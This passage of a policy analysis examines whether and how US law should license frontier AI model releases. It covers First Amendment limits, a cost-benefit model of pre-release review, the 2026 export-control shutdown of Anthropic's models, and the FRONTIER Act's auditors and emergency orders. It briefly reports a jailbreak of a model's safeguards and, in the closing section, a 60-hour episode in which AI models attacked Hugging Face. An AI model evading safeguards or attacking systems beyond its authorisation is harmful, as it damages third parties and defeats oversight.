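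Amodei's proposed power to block training and internal use would address the gap directly, but officials would have to inspect work that companies now keep secret. His proposed waiting period would require less judgment, because an inspector would only have to check what the company uses a model for. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, even if applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months.

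These dangers make a release license incomplete, but it still has some use, because a model that is safe when a few hundred engineers use it can be dangerous when millions of strangers do. Release is also the only stage that outsiders can easily see, which makes the rule easy to police.

### Constitutional limits

Under the First Amendment, a rule that requires people to get government permission before they speak is a *prior restraint*, and courts usually strike such rules down. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms, which researchers use to communicate ideas, but not its weights, the numbers that training produces.

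Their main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged a rule that required a government license to publish his encryption program. A federal trial judge held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the dispute ended without a binding decision.

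If a court treated a model's release as speech, it might apply *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to block a film must quickly go to court and prove that it is unprotected, and can hold it back only briefly in the meantime. For AI, this would shift the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator, reversing the feature that makes a license stricter than ordinary enforcement.

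Courts are more lenient when a permit has nothing to do with a speaker's message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards. An AI license would have the best chance of surviving in court if it covered only abilities such as breaking into computers, and a poor chance if officials also judged a model's political opinions. A license covering instructions for making a poison would fall in between, because a developer could argue that the instructions are information. Mark and Scher predict that a carefully designed approval system would survive.

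*Due process* is the rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away liberty or property. A developer applying for its first license would have a weak due process claim, because it would have no license to lose. Once customers relied on an approved model, the developer could normally expect notice and a hearing before the agency revoked its license. In an emergency, the agency could suspend the license and hold the hearing promptly afterward. Mark and Scher consider these concerns negligible but advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a license.

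They see a bigger obstacle in administrative law. Under the *major questions doctrine*, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance, so basing a licensing system on an old statute would be legally risky. Even with a new law, the usual procedure for writing rules might be too slow. Congress could write the main standards itself and let the agency update only the technical tests, which would also leave officials less room for favoritism.

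### When does review pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a disaster if nobody reviews it before release, *s* the share of such disasters that only prior review would stop, and *H* the harm. If review takes *d* days and each day's delay costs society *c*, it pays when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *d* × *c*.

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, that only prior review would stop 30 percent of disasters, and that a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected gain is

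0.001 × 0.3 × $1 trillion = $300 million.

A 30-day delay at $20 million a day costs $600 million, twice what review saves. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 200, the savings rise to $1.5 billion and review is clearly worthwhile.

| Chance of disaster | Share only review would stop | Expected gain | Cost of 30 days' delay | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | $300 million | $600 million | No |
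| 1 in 500 | 30% | $600 million | $600 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 200 | 30% | $1.5 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | 10% | $500 million | $600 million | No |

These numbers are invented, and people who study AI risk disagree about the real chance of disaster by far more than the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200. The share of disasters that only a review would stop is also uncertain, and it is smaller if tests are poor or if developers would have found the danger themselves. Doubts about testing therefore weaken the case for a license even for people who think a disaster is fairly likely.

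The daily cost is hard to estimate too. A developer's lost sales overstate the cost to society if customers use a competitor's model in the meantime, but understate it if the new model would have been worth far more to customers than its price. The calculation also leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing a license. If the agency held back one safe model in 20 for another 90 days, the average cost per model would rise by $90 million.

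Legislators can change the result by requiring full review for fewer models. Suppose a three-day screening picked out the riskiest fifth of models, which carried 90 percent of the total risk, and only those waited another 30 days. The average cost per model would be $180 million, with $60 million for screening and $120 million for full reviews. The expected gain would fall only from $300 million to $270 million, so review would be worth its cost even if the average chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000.

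Requiring a license for a few unusually capable models is much easier to justify than requiring one for every frontier model, but it requires a quick way to identify those models. Large jumps in training computation and high scores on tests of dangerous skills are imperfect signs, but they only need to show which models deserve a closer look.

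## Has the US government begun to license releases without a statute?

Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI released a new model only to customers the government had cleared. Critics say this amounts to licensing, while the White House denies that companies need its permission.

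### A voluntary process

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the model's ability to find software flaws alarmed officials. President Trump planned a May 21 signing for an executive order on reviewing such models, but he postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on June 2 keeps the draft's voluntary review but rules out reading it as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026).

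Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas the state laws use a published computing threshold. A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not limit how long partners have early access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

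Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This does not rule out requiring a license under agencies' other legal powers, which section 5(a) leaves intact. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government.

### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). A willful violation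 of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Export controls normally restrict what American companies send abroad. Under the *deemed export* rule, they also apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department can immediately require a single company to get a license by sending it an "is informed" letter, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China.

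The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore shut both models down for everyone, so the letter in effect banned their release. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers, but would still have lost its foreign customers and some of its researchers.

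The two sides disagree about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the findings as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

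The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

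### Did the Commerce Department have this power?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter went far beyond those countries, since it also stopped Canadian and British customers from using the models.

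A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do so itself.

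The department could reply that access gives away the technology, because foreign companies can question a model many times and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule does not cover showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

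Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the department's position at least plausible. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools that the rules already cover. But the department's letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify any such answers. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

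The courts have not settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped its case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can therefore make the same claim about another model.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

By June 5, OpenAI had agreed to the voluntary reviews (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later that month, two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

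On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organizations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government responded. TechCentral reported in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* that Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

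CAISI, the federal testing body, then examined the model further. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on July 9. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the tests were voluntary and companies alone decide when to release their models.

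The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official said the administration was also talking to many other companies and did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified.

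The public knows about the framework only from unnamed sources. According to Axios' August 4 *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Models under review would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part in the review, so no single office would be responsible for it.

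Smaller developers may not know whether the framework applies to them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. The secrecy favors the companies that helped shape the rules, because they can plan a launch around a review their competitors have never seen.

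OpenAI has since released more capable models, such as Astra. As of early December 2026, no second order like the one against Anthropic was publicly known. That could mean the voluntary process was working, companies were making concessions in private, or officials had lost interest. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the administration has not published a list of the models it reviewed or what it asked developers to change. The companies also signed separate voluntary commitments at the White House in September.

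### How closely does this resemble a license?

The government's actions had some features of an ordinary license but not others.

| Feature of a license | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Yes, though critics dispute the authority for it | No | No |
| Published standard | No | No | No; the threshold is classified |
| Decision | Letters of June 12, 26 and 30 | Approval reported by a source and denied by the White House | NSA director decides which models are covered |
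| Appeal | Very limited | None | None known |

For 18 days, Anthropic was under a real licensing requirement. But the letter did not explain how Anthropic could get a license, and an appeal would probably not have helped much. Export rules let companies appeal a refusal to an under secretary of commerce, whose superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter. Congress has also exempted export decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company that sues usually has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

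The dispute is mainly about the other developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. On this view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, also describes an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one.

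OpenAI agreed to voluntary reviews a week before the action against Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence against the argument. OpenAI had agreed to let officials examine its models, not to give up the open launch it had planned for GPT-5.6. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability," which suggests it expected that refusing the limits would delay the model further.

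Sacks' defense of the administration also supports its critics' case. If he is right, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model and, when it refused, used their legal powers to force it to comply. Any developer that receives a similar request now has to consider that officials may do the same if it says no. The Center for American Progress overstates the conflict when it calls the June 12 order a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, because section 3(c) of the executive order limits only section 3. But that limit would do little to reassure a company deciding whether to refuse a request.

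"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on the leading developers, but it overstates how settled the system is. Without a licensing law, a developer could legally ignore a request today unless the government issued a further order, which a court might strike down.

### The case for acting quickly

The administration had some reason to hurry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that removed all of those safeguards could have given the public something close to Mythos 5, and users can share a jailbreak within hours, while ordinary rulemaking takes months. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

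The evidence made public since then suggests the danger was small. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. If the result is right, the shutdown gave the public little protection, because anyone could have used another model. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from security teams, although the report concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

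Officials may not have known this on June 12, and acting on incomplete evidence is reasonable when the possible harm is severe. But that justifies a temporary order better than one that lasts "until further notice." The department could have stated its evidence, set an expiry date of a few days, and had CAISI compare Fable 5 with other models in the meantime. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the government's reliance on blunt tools to the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies.

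### Secret criteria and private promises

Without published criteria, it is very hard to tell caution from favoritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a "supply chain risk," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivaled Mythos on June 22, with much less political pushback. The government appears to have treated the two companies unequally, but it restricted OpenAI's next model within days and may have had security reasons for distinguishing between them. A published standard would have let a court or Congress check whether the difference was justified.

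Cooperating with officials did not protect Anthropic either. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy research group. With a license, Anthropic would at least have known what it was allowed to do and on what grounds the government could withdraw permission.

The June 30 letter ended the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. In it, the government reserves the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

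These commitments resemble the safety frameworks that state laws require, but the threat behind them is far greater. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day, losing even 1 percent of revenue during an 18-day shutdown would cost the company about $33 million, or 33 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53. The public can read a state safety framework and ask the attorney general to enforce it, but the detailed terms of Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department are secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company has broken them or whether officials are demanding something unrelated to safety.

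## Can auditors and emergency orders do the work of a license?

The June order against Anthropic had no expiry date and offered no usable appeal. Six weeks later, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would give the government a written procedure for stopping a dangerous model. Developers could still release models without anyone's approval. The government would license private auditors, called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), rather than judge each model itself, and the largest developers would have to hire one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

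### Three tiers of developer

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, places heavier duties on companies with higher revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, counting affiliates. Companies in higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
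| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly compliance audit; register; regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an IVO to assess its safeguards continuously |

The state laws base their threshold only on revenue, at $500 million a year. The federal bill would also cover a startup that had spent $1 billion of its investors' money and earned just over $50 million. A company that spent billions and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, but the government could still fine it for hiding an incident, which the state laws do not allow. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators needless red tape.

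The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law.

### What the auditors would check

In the yearly *compliance audit*, an auditor checks whether a large developer kept its own promises. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted records, but may require that they be read on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

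In the earlier example of the skipped test on industrial control systems, an auditor would compare the tests the framework promised with the records of tests the developer ran, and would probably notice that one was missing. Discovering the violation would no longer require a whistleblower, but it could happen up to a year after the release, when the water company's pumps might already have stopped.

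An IVO has the harder task of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, so it could object to a framework that didn't commit the developer to the test. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

A model can pass this standard even if its developer skips a safety measure that is worth its cost. In the trillion-dollar example, the model's expected harm was $1 billion. If its expected benefits are $5 billion, it passes, even if the developer refuses to buy the $200 million safety measure that would save society $500 million. The bill therefore lets developers leave more danger in place when a model is more useful. Under negligence law, the test would be whether the measure was worth its cost, and it was.

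### The audit cycle

To get a license, an IVO must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with the technology. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

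The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a short exchange:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has fixed or intends to fix |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the under secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

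Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a developer to bargain over the wording before officials see it. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report that too, within seven days. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

None of this delays a release. If a developer releases a model at a random point between two six-monthly reports, the next report comes three months later on average. The under secretary can order an extra assessment when the risk changes significantly, but cannot hold the model back while the IVO carries it out.

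The bill also doesn't clearly require a developer to follow the IVO's advice. A developer could reply on day 14 that it plans to change nothing. The IVO would then write that this response is inadequate, and the public would eventually see a version of that opinion. Penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to violations such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing a deadline. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill sets no separate penalty for breaking them.

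Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, praised the bill but asked Congress to fix this weakness. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

### How an emergency order works

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. An order could, for example, ban just one use of the model or allow access only with certain safeguards.

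Suppose an IVO finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and refers the matter to the secretary on March 1.

The secretary can begin with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination that the danger is imminent. The secretary must first notify the developer, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, the secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly afterward. The secretary serves the order on March 4, and it takes effect at once. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

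The developer has ten days, until March 14, to ask for an expedited hearing. If it waits until the last day, the secretary must rule by April 13. The developer gets to see the information behind the order, and the secretary has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary picks the hearing officer, if there is one.

The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 18, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The secretary can replace it with a *final order*, which requires a full written finding and its factual basis. The department must first apply any relevant test methods it has published. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

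If the government misses the April deadline, it cannot issue a final order on essentially the same facts. A final order is possible only while a provisional one is in force, and the secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on those facts.

The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The court can set the order aside if it is unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious," but under that test judges usually defer to an agency that has explained its decision well. The court cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

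A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before any judge looked at the evidence. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models would have fit within that period. The bill would still have helped Anthropic considerably, because the government would have had to state its case and explain what Anthropic could do to end the restrictions.

Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day. That is around 5 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue, so a company might be tempted to pay it and keep selling. This is unlikely, though, because the court must order the company to comply if the government shows a violation, and anyone who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

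### The only federal route

The bill would make these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another law, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue to stop it. This clause seems to be a direct response to disputes like the one Anthropic had with the Commerce Department, but it applies only to actions taken wholly or substantially because of such a risk.

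That leaves officials a way around the clause. One ground in the June letter was that foreign military intelligence services might get the technology. An official who gave that reason, or who called a danger serious but not yet imminent, could argue that the clause did not apply. The official would then avoid the bill's deadlines, hearing and burden of proof by claiming that the danger was less urgent. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but the developer would be offline while it did.

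Private pressure would be even harder to control. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 after a request, so it had no order to challenge. The clause might cover such a request, since it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. But a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House has little reason to sue over one.

A president has disregarded this kind of clause before. In 1978 Congress declared its surveillance laws the exclusive means of wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorized wiretaps outside those laws, and his lawyers argued that a later statute and his constitutional powers allowed it.

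### Illinois, Virginia and the White House accord

Illinois law will require an outside audit starting in 2028. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which discusses an earlier draft of the federal provisions, calls the Illinois law the closest state parallel to the IVO system. But the law is more like the federal compliance audit, because the auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if those promises were weak.

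Virginia's more cautious law only directs state officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper. A study is a reasonable first step for a state, since it is unclear how many organizations could do the verification.

The largest developers have meanwhile agreed to audits without a law requiring them. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all three.

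The accord is not legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding," according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord also includes a line, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

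The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, each company agreed to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

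These are dates for starting work, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing it, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set a single testing method or establish a common auditor. A company could comply by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow review and publishing nothing. If it publicly claimed to have done more, a state attorney general could sue it for deception, as Bonta has sued OpenAI over its assurances about testing.

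| Audit | What the auditor judges | When it starts | Penalty for having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | One year after enactment | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Whether the safeguards are adequate | One year after the government licenses an IVO that can take on work | Up to $1 million a day |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer followed its framework | January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
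| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Companies hire auditors by December 31, 2026 | None |

### Can a developer's own auditor be independent?

Under all of these arrangements, developers choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the client, and other developers will hear about it.

Public companies in the United States also choose and pay their financial auditors, sometimes with terrible results. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Yet the $52 million was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. An IVO would depend far more on each client, because there may be only five or six very large developers to work for. If it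 had two as clients and lost one, it could lose half its income from assessments.

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law had independent members of a company's board choose its auditor, stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. It also created a public board to inspect auditors' work. The reforms reduced auditors' conflicts of interest, but many audits are still poor. In its 2023 inspections, the public board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since inspectors deliberately pick many riskier audits.

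The FRONTIER Act leaves most such rules for IVOs to the under secretary, who must set requirements on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where an IVO's money comes from. Those regulations could ban consulting and require lead assessors to rotate. These rules would be more secure in the statute, where a new administration could not quietly remove them.

A better solution is to stop the audited company from choosing its auditor. Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the other auditors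 to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a frontier model, so the experiment is better evidence about auditors' honesty than about their skill. But Congress could copy its method at little cost by charging the very large developers a fee, as Illinois already does for administration, and letting the under secretary assign the IVOs. Under the bill, the under secretary can already order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which is similar to the experiment's repeat measurements.

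Fathom favors competition among licensed verifiers, arguing that they would develop better methods than any the government could write into law and that the threat of losing their licenses would keep them honest. Competition probably would improve the methods. But as long as developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers will also compete to cause developers the least trouble, and only a licensing office that watches them closely can prevent that.

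### Too few auditors

An IVO needs people who can find abilities in a model that its developer missed. Most of them work for AI companies, which can pay more than almost anyone else, and the bill is meant to keep IVOs independent of that industry. Strict rules about past employment would exclude many of the best candidates. Financial regulation offers a compromise. An audit firm generally cannot keep a client if one of the client's top financial executives worked on its audit within the previous year. A similar waiting period for IVO staff would let them use their experience without assessing the team they had just left.

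The bill allows for the shortage. An IVO may hire specialist subcontractors, so an accounting firm could manage an assessment and pay a small laboratory to test for biological dangers. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. But developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first suitable one, and would never have to if nobody qualified. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and the department took a year to write its rules and license an IVO, the duty would begin in early 2029.

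Scarcity also weakens the threat to revoke a license. Andersen stopped auditing public companies after its criminal conviction over Enron, leaving four large firms. In 2005, the Justice Department investigated one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters. It agreed not to pursue a conviction in exchange for $456 million and reforms, partly because losing KPMG would have damaged the audit market. An official overseeing two or three IVOs would face the same difficulty.

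### Immunity for auditors

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in an emergency. The victim would have to show that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a danger so great that harm was highly probable, so proving carelessness or even recklessness would not be enough. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's internal documents until a judge had let the case proceed.

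Someone who lost only property could not sue, but the immunity, oddly, seems to cover only losses from catastrophic risks. The water company might therefore be able to sue an IVO over its $40 million loss, even though the victims of a $4 billion attack on the power grid could not.

The case for immunity is that nobody would do the assessments without it. An IVO might earn tens of millions of dollars from an assessment and face a claim for hundreds of billions, which no insurer would cover. The threat of such a claim would also deter little, because a small organization could not pay it.

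That argument supports a cap on liability better than it supports immunity. Financial auditors can be sued for their failures and still find the work profitable. Ernst & Young paid $335 million in 1999 to settle claims by shareholders of Cendant, which had published fraudulent accounts. Congress could make a careless IVO liable for up to, say, ten times its fee, and require it to carry insurance for that amount. The insurer would then have a reason to check the IVO's work, and the IVO could pass the cost of the insurance on to developers.

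Without lawsuits, losing its license is almost the only punishment an IVO faces. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports, but its penalties for violating the audit rules apply only to developers. General federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, which covers fraud but not sloppy work. An IVO keeps its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it could protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of. Officials might then have trouble telling the serious warnings from the defensive ones.

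### When an order comes too late

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for about 60 hours. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the attack, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. But the act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident and an IVO 72 hours to refer an imminent danger, so OpenAI's report could lawfully have arrived after the attack was over.

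An emergency order also achieves little once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, or once someone has used the model to make a virus.

Supporters can answer that a license also fails in these cases if the authority's tests miss the danger. They can also point out that an emergency order need not wait for a release, because it can cover development and internal use. If an IVO discovered before launch that a model could help an amateur make a virus, the secretary could block the launch. When testing clearly reveals a danger, the auditors and the order could together provide most of the protection of a license, and could cover models that a release license would miss.

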